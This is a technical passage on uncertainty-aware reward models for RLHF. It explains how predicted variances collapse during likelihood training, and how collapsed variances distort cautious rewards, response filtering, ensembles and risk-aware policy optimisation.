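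A similar runaway occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss with an *implicit reward*, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, observe that these implicit rewards tend towards infinite size. They prove that if no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is infinite at every global minimum. The policy then gives every rejected response a probability of zero. This holds for any positive β, which can slow the approach to this degenerate solution but not prevent it. Some of these minima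 put nearly all the probability on responses that never appear in the training data. In DPO, the noise scale is also part of β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that β equals the strength of the pull towards the starting model divided by the scale of the raters' noise.

### What split votes settle

Suppose that three of four raters prefer response 1. Whether the developer trains on the four votes or on a soft label of 0.75, the average loss for the pair is

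−0.75 log Φ(z) − 0.25 log(1 − Φ(z)).

The last term grows without limit as z goes to infinity, so the best z is finite. The loss is lowest, at 0.562, when Φ(z) = 0.75, or z = 0.674. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the last term disappears and z again grows without limit. As with averaged grades, discarding the dissenting rating removes the evidence that limits the model's confidence.

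But the split fixes only the ratio of the mean gap to the combined standard deviation. A mean gap of 0.674 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a loss of 0.562, and so does a gap of 0.00674 with a combined standard deviation of 0.01. With score data, one grade of 3 and one of 4 determined σ = 0.5, because grades come in known units. Votes have no units, so extra votes on the same pair make the estimate of the ratio more precise but give no information about the scale.

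Unanimous pairs still have no finite best ratio, and with few raters, unanimity is common even when opinion is divided. If 90% of all possible raters prefer response 1, the correct ratio is 1.28. But four randomly chosen raters will all prefer response 1 in about 66% of cases, and fitting the training label exactly would then require an infinite ratio. A flexible network can keep the ratio near 0.674 on a pair where raters split three to one while shrinking σ on the unanimous pairs around it.

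Soft labels also did not prevent overconfidence in Fang and colleagues' experiments. They trained reward models on soft labels from HelpSteer3, another dataset with several raters per pair, and tested them on PPE-P, a benchmark for reward models. The Gaussian model chose the preferred response in 60.3% of pairs, with an average NLL of 0.932, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels did so in 60.9%, with an NLL of 0.862. Predicting 50% for every pair would give an NLL of 0.693, so both models were far too confident on new pairs. This is what one would expect after a runaway ratio, although the change of dataset may also have contributed. The problem was milder after training on MultiPref, where the Gaussian model's NLL was 0.680.

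### How PURM's loss pulls on the variance

In PURM, the model of Sun and colleagues, the probability of the recorded choice is the average of logistic(x) over draws of x from a Gaussian with mean m = μ₁ − μ₂ and standard deviation s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If s = 0, every draw equals m and the probability is logistic(m), so PURM becomes a Bradley-Terry model with μ₁ and μ₂ as the rewards.

The table shows how s affects a pair that the means order correctly (m = 2) and one that they order wrongly (m = −2).

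| s | Probability, m = 2 | NLL, m = 2 | Probability, m = −2 | NLL, m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 2.127 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.169 | 0.16 | 1.861 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.22 | 1.493 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.391 | 0.32 | 1.127 |

Any spread lowers the probability and raises the loss for the correctly ordered pair, while spread lowers the loss for the misordered pair. Sun and colleagues explain this by the shape of the logistic function, which is concave above zero and convex below it. Averaging over a concave curve gives less than the value at the mean, and averaging over a convex curve gives more. Their explanation is incomplete because a Gaussian centred above zero also extends below zero, where the function is convex.

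Grouping the draws into pairs at equal distances from the mean completes the argument. With m = 2, draws of 4 and 0 have logistic values of 0.982 and 0.5, which average 0.741, compared with 0.881 at the mean itself. In general, for two draws at a distance d on either side of m,

average of logistic(m + d) and logistic(m − d) = ½ + ½ × sinh(m) / (cosh(m) + cosh(d)).

Because sinh(m) has the same sign as m and cosh(d) grows with d, increasing d moves the average towards ½, from above if m is positive and from below if m is negative. The two draws in each pair are equally likely, and a larger s moves them further apart in every pair. So for fixed means, the loss always falls as s shrinks on a correctly ordered comparison, and as s grows on a misordered one.

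The derivation shows only that s responds to whether the model's prediction agrees with the training label. If an unusual rater chose the worse response and the network has memorised that choice, the pair counts as correct and its s shrinks. Sun and colleagues go further, claiming that the model becomes more confident in its correct predictions and less confident in its incorrect ones, in line with human intuition about uncertainty. They also report that its average uncertainty responded to deliberately flipped labels.

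Variance growth on misordered pairs may also be temporary. While m is negative, the probability of the recorded choice stays below ½ however large s becomes, so the NLL for that pair stays above 0.693. Reversing the order of the means can lower the loss much further, and once a flexible network has done so, reducing s lowers the loss on that pair.

Unlike the Thurstone loss, PURM's loss cannot approach zero through a shrinking spread alone. In the example with m = 2, shrinking the spread lowers the loss only to 0.127, and lowering it further requires a larger mean difference. On separable data, a smaller spread and a larger mean difference together lower the loss.

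Split votes give PURM a finite target, but they do not determine the variance of an isolated pair. For a three-to-one split, PURM can produce the target probability of 0.75 with a mean difference of 1.10 and s = 0, or with a mean difference of about 1.8 and s = 2. If every response appears in only one pair and the network's means are unconstrained, a model with no variance fits the votes as well as any other. Only votes that link several responses, or the network's tendency to produce similar outputs for similar responses, can then favour a positive variance.

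Because the logistic function has a fixed width, multiplying m and s by the same factor changes PURM's predicted probability, but only slightly when rewards are large. With m = 1 and s = 2, PURM gives a probability of about 0.65. Multiplying both by ten raises this to 0.69, which the Thurstone model gives at either scale, and multiplying by ten again changes it by less than 0.001. The scale of a PURM model is therefore also almost free once its means and standard deviations have grown far beyond 1.

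## How gradient training reaches a variance spike

A training run may not keep lowering the loss, even when the loss can fall without limit. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly computing the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter) and moving each parameter a short way in the direction that reduces the loss. The size of each move is the size of the gradient times the learning rate (or step size). Whether a run ends in a variance spike depends on how large these gradients are and how often training returns to the same label.

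### The gradients for the mean and the variance

For one grade y with residual r = y − μ, the gradients of the NLL are

- with respect to μ: −r / σ²
- with respect to σ²: (σ² − r²) / (2σ⁴)

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the mean moves towards the label, and it moves faster when the variance is small. The gradient for the variance is positive when the variance is larger than the squared residual and negative when it is smaller, so the variance moves towards the squared residual.

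Suppose a rater gave a 4 and the network predicts a mean of 3 with σ = 1. The variance and the squared residual are both 1, so at first the mean rises and the variance doesn't change. By the time the mean reaches 3.5, the squared residual is 0.25 and the variance has started to fall. A smaller variance increases the gradient for the mean, so the mean approaches 4 faster, which makes the variance fall further. With a residual of 0.5, the gradient for the mean has size 0.5 at σ = 1 and size 2 at σ = 0.5.

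Once the network has memorised the label, r is zero and the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance is 1 / (2σ²). This is positive at every σ, so gradient descent keeps lowering the variance. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) call this variance overfitting and expect it wherever a network has enough capacity to fit noisy training labels exactly.

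The variance can collapse without the residual first reaching exactly zero. If μ and log σ can move freely for one response and the steps are small, the logarithm of r²/σ² changes at the rate 2(1 − r²/σ²) − 2/σ². This rate is negative whenever σ is below 1, so the residual shrinks faster than σ and does less and less to keep σ from shrinking.

### How fast σ falls

The speed of the collapse depends on which quantity the network adjusts. The table gives the gradient for a label that the network already fits exactly.

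| σ | Gradient in σ² | Gradient in σ | Gradient in log σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 100 | 1 |

If training adjusted the variance σ² directly, the variance would fall faster as it shrank. Each small step of size η would lower σ⁴ by about η, so starting from σ = 1, the variance would reach zero after about 1/η steps, or 1,000 steps at η = 0.001.

Gaussian heads usually avoid this by predicting a logarithm. The gradient with respect to log σ is 1 − r²/σ², which is 1 at every σ when the residual r is zero. Each step subtracts the learning rate η from log σ, so σ falls exponentially without reaching zero. At η = 0.001, it takes about 4,600 steps to go from 1 to 0.01 and another 4,600 to go from 0.01 to 0.0001.

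A head that predicts log σ² has a gradient of ½, and a given change in log σ² changes log σ by half as much. Under plain gradient descent, σ therefore falls a quarter as fast. The softplus function is close to an exponential when its output is small, so a softplus head ends up with the same steady decline. Jordahn and colleagues describe the variance as falling at an accelerating rate, which is true when the variance is a free parameter. Their networks used softplus, which makes the decay exponential instead.

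These speeds depend on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so halving a gradient barely changes the step. With Adam, a log σ² head therefore collapses about half as fast as a log σ head, instead of a quarter as fast with plain gradient descent.

With comparison data, the gradient that shrinks σ weakens as the model becomes confident. Under the Thurstone loss, the gradient with respect to a common change in log σ for both responses is zφ(z)/Φ(z), where z is the standardised gap and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. This is 0.29 at z = 0.707, 0.013 at z = 3 and about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at z = 7.07. In PURM, the gradient also weakens as the spread s shrinks. For a mean difference of 2, the gradient with respect to log s is only about 0.0009 at s = 0.1. Gradient descent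 on comparison data can therefore leave σ at a moderate size even where σ = 0 would give a lower loss. On grades, the gradient that shrinks σ for a memorised label does not weaken.

### When the mean begins to overshoot

A narrow Gaussian also makes training unstable. One gradient step on the mean changes the residual from r to

r × (1 − η/σ²).

The residual shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires the step size η to be less than twice the variance (η < 2σ²). At σ = 1 any step size below 2 is stable, but at σ = 0.01 the limit is 0.0002. If σ is 1 when the network memorises the label, a run with η = 0.001 reaches its limit about 3,800 steps later, when σ has fallen to 0.022.

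Past the limit, each step overshoots the label by more than the previous error. The table shows training on a single grade of 3 with η = 0.001, starting from a nearly perfect prediction. Each step updates μ and log σ together.

| Step | μ | σ | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.001 | 0.0100 | −3.68 |
| 1 | 2.991 | 0.0100 | −3.28 |
| 2 | 3.081 | 0.0100 | 29.3 |
| 3 | 2.267 | 0.0107 | 2,358 |
| 4 | 8.71 | 1.20 | 12.5 |

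An error of 0.001 grows until the loss jumps into the thousands. The large residual then pushes σ back up, which stops the overshooting but leaves the mean far outside the rating scale. The mean then moves back towards the label, and the collapse can begin again. A sudden jump in training loss followed by an apparent recovery can therefore be a symptom of variance spikes, although a bad batch of data can look similar.

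A residual of exactly zero would stay at zero, but updates for other examples keep changing the shared weights, so there is nearly always a small error to amplify. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) credits a 2018 paper by Takahashi and colleagues with identifying this instability at well-fitted points.

In a network, the learning rate applies to the weights, so the effective step in μ can be much larger. If the output layer computes μ from a vector of 4,096 numbers, each of typical size 1, one update on a single example moves μ by about 4,097 times the learning rate times the gradient. A learning rate of 0.00001 then acts like a step size of 0.041 in μ, which puts the stability limit at σ = 0.14, even before counting changes in the backbone. Averaging over a batch reduces the contribution of each example. Capping the gradient's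 size (clipping) and using Adam both limit how far one jump can go, but neither removes the pull that narrows σ.

### Badly fitted responses with a large variance

The factor 1/σ² can also cause the opposite failure: a large variance prevents the network from improving a poor prediction. Suppose one response has a residual of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, and another has a residual of 1 and σ = 1, so both variances match the squared residuals. The gradient for the mean has size 10 for the first response and 1 for the second, so the worse prediction gets the smaller correction. Under squared error, its correction would be ten times larger than that of the better prediction.

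*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) shows this with a very easy problem, training a network on the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. Training with squared error gave the best possible fit to the mean after about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian NLL, much of the curve was still badly fitted after 10 million updates, and changing the optimiser or the architecture did not reliably help.

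The network first learned roughly the best straight line and widened σ to cover the errors. Errors above and below the line then balanced, so little pushed the mean away from it. When the network began to follow the curve on one side, the variance shrank there and the gradients grew. Seitzer and colleagues point out that dividing by the variance has the same effect on the mean as sampling some examples less often. Uniform sampling would have picked each point with a probability of about 10⁻³, but the effective probability for points in the badly fitted region dropped to about 10⁻⁵.

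Training with the ordinary Gaussian NLL also produced poor means on more realistic problems. Across 12 standard regression datasets, squared error had the best accuracy, or was statistically tied for the best, on all 12, while the NLL achieved this on five. In a task predicting how an object would slide, the NLL-trained model had a root mean squared error of 0.0192, compared with 0.0068 for squared error. It assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the data and learned little from it, although those examples contained the most important physical interactions.

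Researchers disagree about how common this failure is in large networks. Jordahn and colleagues did not see it when, for example, they predicted people's ages from photographs: the average error was 4.86 years with the Gaussian NLL and 4.88 years with squared error. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the validation NLL was lowest, before the mean had finished improving. Early stopping does not explain the sine curve result, because the network still fitted the curve badly after 10 million updates. However, a small network trained on a one-dimensional curve is a poor guide to how a pretrained language model behaves.

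If a reward model has the problem, both failures could occur in a single run. The model would predict spikes for easy responses, while for a difficult legal answer it could keep a wrong mean and a large σ that looks like disagreement among raters.

### Two regularisation strengths and five regimes

Regularisation penalises complicated solutions, usually by adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Wong-Toi and colleagues mapped how it changes the outcome when one network predicts the mean and another predicts the precision, 1/σ². Their loss is

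ρ × NLL + (1 − ρ) × [γ × (squared weights of the mean network) + (1 − γ) × (squared weights of the precision network)].

ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the data relative to all regularisation. At ρ = 1 the loss is the plain NLL. γ divides the regularisation between the mean and precision networks, so γ = 1 leaves the precision unregularised and γ = 0 leaves the mean unregularised. Plotting the results for many pairs of ρ and γ gives what physicists call a phase diagram, a map of regions where a system behaves differently.

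| Region | Regularisation | Predicted mean | Predicted σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-I | So strong that the data hardly count | Constant | Constant |
| U-II | Strong on the mean | Nearly flat | Wide enough to cover the errors |
| O-I | Weak overall, or weak on the mean | Passes through the training labels | Almost zero |
| O-II | Enough on the mean to stop memorisation, little on the precision | Misses many labels | Matches each residual |
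| S | Moderate on both | Follows the data without memorising it | Follows the noise |

In region O-I, the variance collapses across the whole training set. The region covers a wide range of γ, including values that regularise the precision heavily, because even a single shared σ can become tiny once the mean fits every label. Regularising only the variance network can therefore fail when the mean network can memorise the labels.

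At weak regularisation, the boundary between U-II and O-I is sharp. A small change in the penalties can switch the model from an almost flat mean with wide Gaussians to a memorised mean with spikes, without passing through a good fit. A healthy σ at one setting therefore doesn't guarantee that a slightly weaker penalty is safe. The transition through region S is smoother, but finding that region requires a search over regularisation strengths.

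Wong-Toi and colleagues tested 22 values of each strength and averaged six runs. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on simulated datasets of 64 points and on four public datasets with between 204 and 6,379 training examples. To improve stability, they trained only the mean for the first half of each run and clipped the gradients. Networks with one or two hidden layers gave similar maps on the one dataset where they tried them.

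The same regions appeared, with softer boundaries, when smooth functions with a penalty on steep slopes replaced the networks, so the pattern doesn't depend on a particular architecture. But training on the three smallest public datasets lasted 500,000 epochs (complete passes through the data), far longer than reward models usually train. The map therefore shows the results of long training, and a short run may stop well before reaching them.

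### Evidence from larger networks

Jordahn and colleagues measured the collapse in networks closer to current practice. They trained a graph neural network on QM9, a dataset of molecular properties with 110,000 training molecules. They trained ResNet50, an image network, on 19,284 face photographs from UTKFace labelled with age, and a transformer on two tables, a table of Californian house prices and a table of songs with their release years.

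Each network predicted a mean and a variance. The NLL on test data was computed twice, the second time with every predicted variance multiplied by one constant chosen on held-out data. The table gives results for networks trained with the ordinary Gaussian NLL.

| Prediction task | Test NLL as trained | Test NLL after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| QM9, polarisability | 127 | −1.36 |
| QM9, energy of the highest occupied orbital | 281 | −1.94 |
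| QM9, zero-point vibrational energy | −4.49 | −4.81 |
| UTKFace, age | 27.4 | 3.37 |
| California Housing, price | 0.679 | 0.546 |
| Year, release year | 3.43 | 3.38 |

The first two QM9 results and the age result are extremely poor before rescaling. If the chosen constant was close to the best one for the test data, we can roughly estimate from the drop in NLL that the average squared error was about 263 times the predicted variance for polarisability and about 53 times for age. The predicted standard deviations were therefore about 16 and 7 times too small. The orbital-energy figure varied greatly between runs, with a standard error of 173, so its exact size is unreliable.

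Changing the loss alone did not prevent the collapse. On UTKFace, three alternative training methods had test NLLs of 54.9, 12.1 and 104 before rescaling. In these experiments the collapse destroyed the scale of the variance, but the networks often still ranked examples correctly by uncertainty, which is why rescaling by a single constant could correct so much of the error.

The variance hardly collapsed on the two tabular datasets. Jordahn and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, which ended training before the networks could memorise the labels. Early stopping did not help on QM9 and UTKFace. They always decided when to stop by the accuracy of the predicted mean on held-out data, which can keep improving after a large network has fitted its training labels. A developer who saves the reward model with the most accurate mean may therefore save one whose variance has already collapsed.

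QM9 training could run for up to 1,000 epochs and UTKFace training for up to 200. The experiments show that large networks can collapse in this way on realistic data, but they don't show how quickly a reward model would.

### What delays or hastens collapse in a reward model

None of these experiments trained a reward model, so the effects of common reward-model settings must be inferred from the gradients. The number of epochs is probably the most important setting. During the first epoch, the network predicts each label before training on it, so σ moves towards roughly the typical size of the model's error on new responses. From the second epoch, the residuals also reflect what the network has memorised. Training for one epoch should therefore delay collapse considerably compared with training for several.

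Small datasets have a similar effect. In 10,000 steps of ten examples each, training visits every label once if there are 100,000 labels and 100 times if there are 1,000. A duplicated prompt and response with the same grade acts like an extra epoch for that label, even in a one-epoch run. Duplicates with different grades help keep σ from shrinking. If only the prompt is repeated, the effect is weaker and depends on how similarly the network represents the different responses.

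A low learning rate slows the decline in σ. In the earlier example with 4,096 numbers and a learning rate of 0.00001, each update on a memorised label lowers log σ by about 0.041. If no other examples interfered, σ would take nearly 50 such updates to fall from 1 to 0.14. Many similar responses with tiny residuals could produce the same fall in a single epoch, because each update also narrows σ for the others. A low learning rate also allows a narrower spike before the mean becomes unstable, since the smallest stable σ is proportional to the square root of the learning rate.

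The shared backbone can both hinder and help the formation of a spike. Similar responses have similar internal vectors, so a normal residual on one helps keep σ from shrinking on the others. The network has to learn to separate a response from its neighbours before it can place a spike there alone. However, Stirn and colleagues show that the gradients from the mean and variance outputs add together in the shared layers. For equal residuals, a response with σ = 0.1 contributes 100 times as much to the mean's gradient as one with σ = 1. Once some responses have a small σ, their remaining errors can dominate the updates to the backbone, which helps the network memorise those responses.

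A network too small to memorise its data still has residuals after training, so its predicted variance does not collapse. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, fitted networks of three sizes to 5,000 noise-free points on a curve. The two smaller networks could not fit the whole curve, and their predicted variance was large where their predictions were wrong. A backbone with billions of parameters is unlikely to have this protection, at least if developers train all of it.

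Limited numerical precision can stop σ from falling, but only for some labels. Suppose three raters gave 3, 3 and 4, and the developer trains on the average, 3.333. In bfloat16, the closest the predicted mean can get is 3.328, which leaves a residual of about 0.005, so the best σ is also about 0.005. Whole-number grades don't have this limit because bfloat16 represents them exactly. If the weights are also in bfloat16, rounding discards updates smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight, which can stall training. In the older float16 format, a σ of 0.0001 gives a variance of 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero, and a program that then divides by the variance gets an infinite or undefined loss.

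## What a collapsed variance does to reward estimates and policy training

Most uses of a predicted variance give the predicted mean more influence when the variance is small. A collapsed variance therefore gives the most influence to a mean that the network may have copied from a single rater. The damage is limited when the developer subtracts the variance from the reward, but it can be much larger when the developer divides by the variance.

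### Subtracting the uncertainty or ranking by a low quantile

Suppose a careless answer, A, has one rating in the training data, a 4 from a rater in a hurry. Other raters would have given it 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, but the network has memorised the 4. Answer B, a better response to the same prompt, would get 3.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network predicts both numbers correctly. The table shows each answer's score under the mean alone and under two of the cautious rules introduced earlier.

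| Rule | A, σ = 1 (accurate) | A, σ = 0.1 | A, σ = 0.01 | B, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Mean − variance / (2β), with β = 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 3.55 |
| 1% quantile | 1.67 | 3.77 | 3.98 | 2.64 |

A wins on the mean alone because of its memorised score. Both cautious rules would correct this mistake if σ were accurate, but neither does when σ has collapsed. Even a partial collapse is enough, since A wins once its σ is below 0.67 under the variance deduction or below 0.59 under the quantile rule.

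Deducting the variance is now worse than deducting nothing, because it still lowers B's score and widens A's lead from 0.2 to 0.45. The policy that maximises the usual RLHF objective gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). If A and B start out equally likely, A ends up 1.5 times as likely as B when the developer ignores the variance, 2.5 times as likely with the collapsed variance, and only a third as likely with an accurate variance.

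A more cautious setting makes this worse. At β = 0.05 the deduction is ten times larger, so B's score falls to 1.3 while A's stays just under 4.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the deduction from a more general formula for a cautious reward, −β log(average of exp(−r/β)), where the average is over the predicted distribution of the reward r. When the distribution comes from several reward models, the formula approaches their average score as β grows and their lowest score as β shrinks to zero. But if the distribution has collapsed to a point at 4, the formula gives 4 at every β, so changing β cannot make the reward more cautious. The paper notes that tuning the size of the deduction by hand may compensate for inaccurate variances, but accurate variances become essential if β sets the deduction instead.

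Whether subtracting the variance from the reward helps is unsettled, even when the variances are accurate. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured the chance that a trained policy is worse than its starting policy. In a simulation with 50 possible responses and known variances, this chance was 16.3% when they subtracted nothing, 16.9% when they subtracted a tenth of the variance, and 29.1% when they subtracted all of it. *A Unifying Lens* is purely theoretical and protects against a worst-case reward, which is a different goal. If subtracting the variance has little effect, losing that effect when the variance collapses also matters little.

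### Discarding uncertain responses

A filter that discards responses with a large variance keeps every collapsed one, so collapsed responses make up a larger share of the data that remains. For example, if 10% of training pairs have falsely small variances and the developer keeps the half with the smallest variances, all of those pairs remain and make up 20% of the filtered data.

Lou and colleagues used URM to filter out responses whose uncertainty was above a threshold. On 2,000 held-out prompts, the reward model was more accurate on the responses that remained. They also tested filtering in iterative DPO, which alternates between generating responses and training on them. The policy answered each of 8,000 prompts several times, and URM ranked the answers to form preference pairs. Training on all the pairs gave poor results and could make the policy worse. Training on only the less uncertain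 half produced a better policy than training with a standard reward model that had been matched to the starting policy.

In their last test, Lou and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF method, and penalised responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. GPT-4 compared the trained policies with the starting model. The policy trained without a penalty won 60.2% of the time. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all raised the win rate, and 50 worked best. Lou and colleagues suggest that the lower thresholds left too few acceptable responses to learn from.

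These results show that filtering can help when the variance is informative, but they don't show what happens when the variance has collapsed. Lou and colleagues used the likelihood-trained URM, whose variance stayed at a reasonable size. They trained it for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000002, and both settings should delay a collapse.

The best threshold also suggests that the filter was detecting something other than disagreement among raters. URM's uncertainty is the sum of the variances of its attributes, and HelpSteer2 has five attributes graded on five-point scales. The variance of each attribute's grades is at most 4, when half the raters choose each end of the scale, so the sum cannot exceed 20. Unless Lou and colleagues rescaled the grades, a total above 50 cannot be the variance of real ratings. It may still be a useful sign that the response is unlike the training data.

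Adding up the attributes gives partial protection against spikes. If each of five attributes has a variance of 1 and one of them collapses, the total variance falls only from 5 to 4. But the total can therefore look normal even when the most important attribute, such as helpfulness, has collapsed.

### Combining several reward models

A standard way to combine several estimates is to weight each by its precision, 1/σ². Suppose four reward models each give a response a mean of 3 with σ = 1, and a fifth has memorised a score of 5 and gives it σ = 0.01. The fifth model gets 10,000 times the weight of each of the others. The weighted average is 4.999, compared with a plain average of 3.4. If the developer treats the models as independent, the combined σ is also about 0.01.

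BRME scores each response with five Gaussian heads and uses the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. Yan and colleagues call this mean the nominal reward. If one head's variance has collapsed, the nominal reward comes from that head, and the other four don't affect it.

BRME's data split makes this more likely for training examples. Each head trains on a different 20% of the data, so only one head trains on any given example, and it can memorise that example and shrink its σ there. The other four heads' scores could reveal a bad target, but the rule discards them. BRME's targets come from an earlier Bradley-Terry model, so the head would be memorising that model's errors, including any learned from mislabelled comparisons.

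On new responses, choosing the smallest of the five heads' predicted standard deviations tends to select a head that underestimates σ. If the heads' errors are independent and typically a factor of two in either direction, the selected σ is on average less than half the correct value.

The rule may still have some merit, because a small σ could indicate that a head has trained on many similar responses. Yan and colleagues report that the nominal reward identified the preferred response in 75.6% of test pairs, compared with 74.5% for an ordinary single-score model. But BRME differs from the ordinary model in its loss and number of heads too, so the comparison doesn't show that the selection rule caused the improvement.

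Their PPO experiments offer a more direct comparison. They trained policies on λ × a nominal objective + (1 − λ) × a worst-case objective. The nominal objective uses the reward from the head with the smallest σ, and the worst-case objective uses the lowest reward from any head. After 800 steps, the policy trained only on the worst-case objective (λ = 0) did better than the one trained only on the nominal objective (λ = 1) on 15 of 16 benchmarks and tied on the other. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy was 33.2% before PPO, 31.5% at λ = 1, 35.7% at λ = 0 and 36.4% at λ = 0.6.

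Policies trained on the lowest reward from any head beat policies trained on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. This is consistent with the smallest-σ rule picking unreliable heads, but most of the differences were small. Taking the minimum might also have helped for an unrelated reason, since any one head has errors that a policy can exploit. Under the minimum rule, a collapsed head with a falsely high mean does little harm because any lower score from another head replaces it. A falsely low mean can still set the reward, but Yan and colleagues found that scoring too low was usually less harmful than scoring too high.

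### Dividing by the variance during policy training

Banerjee and colleagues propose risk-aware policy optimisation (RAPO), which replaces each reward R with

(R − c) / σ²,

where c is the precision-weighted average reward of the responses to the same prompt. They prove that this weighting gives the lowest chance of ending up with a worse policy, provided that the errors in the rewards are Gaussian, the variances are correct and the policy moves only a short way in a suitable direction. The version that they use in PPO only approximates these conditions.

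Suppose the policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, all with an accurate σ of 1. Fifteen have a reward of 0 and one has a reward of 1. RAPO gives the response with the higher reward a score of 0.94 and each of the others −0.06. If the σ of that response collapses to 0.01, its score rises to about 15 and the others fall to about −1. The baseline c is now almost equal to that response's reward, so training pushes the policy away from every response with a lower reward.

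Because c moves with the collapsed response, that response's score cannot grow much beyond 15. This limit no longer applies when two responses to the same prompt collapse. If both have σ = 0.01 and their rewards differ by 1, their scores are about 5,000 and −5,000.

RAPO worked well in the PPO experiments, where the variances came from an ensemble of 20 reward models instead of a Gaussian head. A separate reward model, trained on human judgements, was used in place of the true reward. With the loosest limit on how far the policy could move, Qwen2.5-7B ended up worse than its starting point 64.3% of the time under ordinary PPO. Subtracting a tenth of the variance reduced this only to 62.3%, while RAPO reduced it to 4.7%. For Pythia-1.4B, the improvement with RAPO was smaller, from 37.8% to 24.7%. Dividing by the variance evidently has a much larger effect than subtracting a small fraction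 of it, so false variances should also do more damage when the method divides by them.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) also tried a different formula, which multiplies the variance by the term that holds the policy near its starting point. Making a response a thousand times more likely then carries a penalty of 6.9 units of reward at σ = 1, but only 0.0007 at σ = 0.01, so a collapsed variance removes nearly all of the restraint on that response. In a simulation with three possible responses, using the variance reduced the chance of a worse policy from 39% to 0.15%, but the simulation used the correct variances.

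Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a formula that limits the damage. They modify group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to a prompt and gives each an *advantage*, its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards the response. Pan and colleagues multiply it by

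signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the noise variance comes from the width of a predicted interval around the reward. The signal variance is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance, and it also replaces the group's variance in the advantage.

In their example, the reward model gives 20 to a padded answer full of buzzwords and 8 to a concise, useful one, in a group of four with an average of 9. Ordinary GRPO gives these answers advantages of 1.66 and −0.15. If the padded answer has a noise variance of 150 and the others have 1 (invented numbers), its advantage falls to 0.17. If its noise variance has collapsed to zero, its advantage is 1.67. A collapse therefore removes the protection against noisy rewards but leaves this answer with almost the same advantage as under ordinary GRPO. Even with accurate variances, the concise answer keeps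 a negative advantage because the group average still includes the 20 at full weight.

Pan and colleagues predict quantiles instead of a Gaussian and adjust the intervals on held-out data. The adjustment changes how many neighbouring quantiles an interval covers, so it cannot make an interval wider than the gap between the lowest and highest predicted quantiles. If all the quantiles have collapsed onto one label, the interval stays narrow.

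Their experiments show only that the intervals help identify accurate predictions. On HelpSteer, a dataset of graded responses, the mean squared error was 0.387 on the half of the test set with the narrowest intervals, compared with 0.611 on a random half for a model without uncertainty estimates. They leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

### Choosing what to label next

Developers who can afford more ratings may collect them for the responses with the largest predicted variance. A collapsed response then gets the lowest priority, even though a second rating would be especially useful there. In the earlier example with one grade of 3 and one of 4, the second grade kept σ at 0.5. If the developer never collects a second grade, the spike and the memorised score both remain after the next round of training.

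The rating budget goes to responses with a large σ instead of those with collapsed variance. Some of the large-σ responses have poorly fitted means, and new ratings could help. Raters disagree about others, and more ratings would not change that. Choosing some responses at random could include some with collapsed variance, though a small sample would miss most of them.

### Training examples and new responses

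A spike on a training example does the most direct harm when the developer uses that example again, for instance to filter the training set or decide which responses to relabel. A spike confined to one training response would hardly affect PPO or GRPO, because they score text that the policy has just written, which will rarely match a training response word for word.

A network uses the same weights to score new text, so responses similar to those whose variance collapsed in training may also get a very small σ. In the image and molecule networks of Jordahn and colleagues, some collapsed standard deviations were roughly 7 to 16 times too small on test data. If one response in 1,000 has a high mean and a falsely small σ, a batch of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Policy training favors high-scoring responses, so it can then make these errors more common.

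The variance on new text can also be too large. Lou and colleagues found that URM's variances were much larger on multiplications of randomly chosen numbers than on training examples with consistent grades. The three multiplication answers they print are all correct, so raters with a calculator should agree about them. The large variance may be a useful warning that the text is unfamiliar, but is a poor estimate of disagreement. The small variances on the training examples are equally hard to interpret, because either consistent grades or memorisation would produce them.

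A small σ also doesn't mean that the model's own error is small. When Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models in the same way, the typical variance of their scores for one response was between about 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 20, a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variance came from models that scored everything higher or lower, which doesn't affect rankings. But the difference between two responses' scores also varied between models, especially on chat prompts. A Gaussian head trained by likelihood on ratings doesn't measure this variation, even if its σ accurately estimates rater disagreement.

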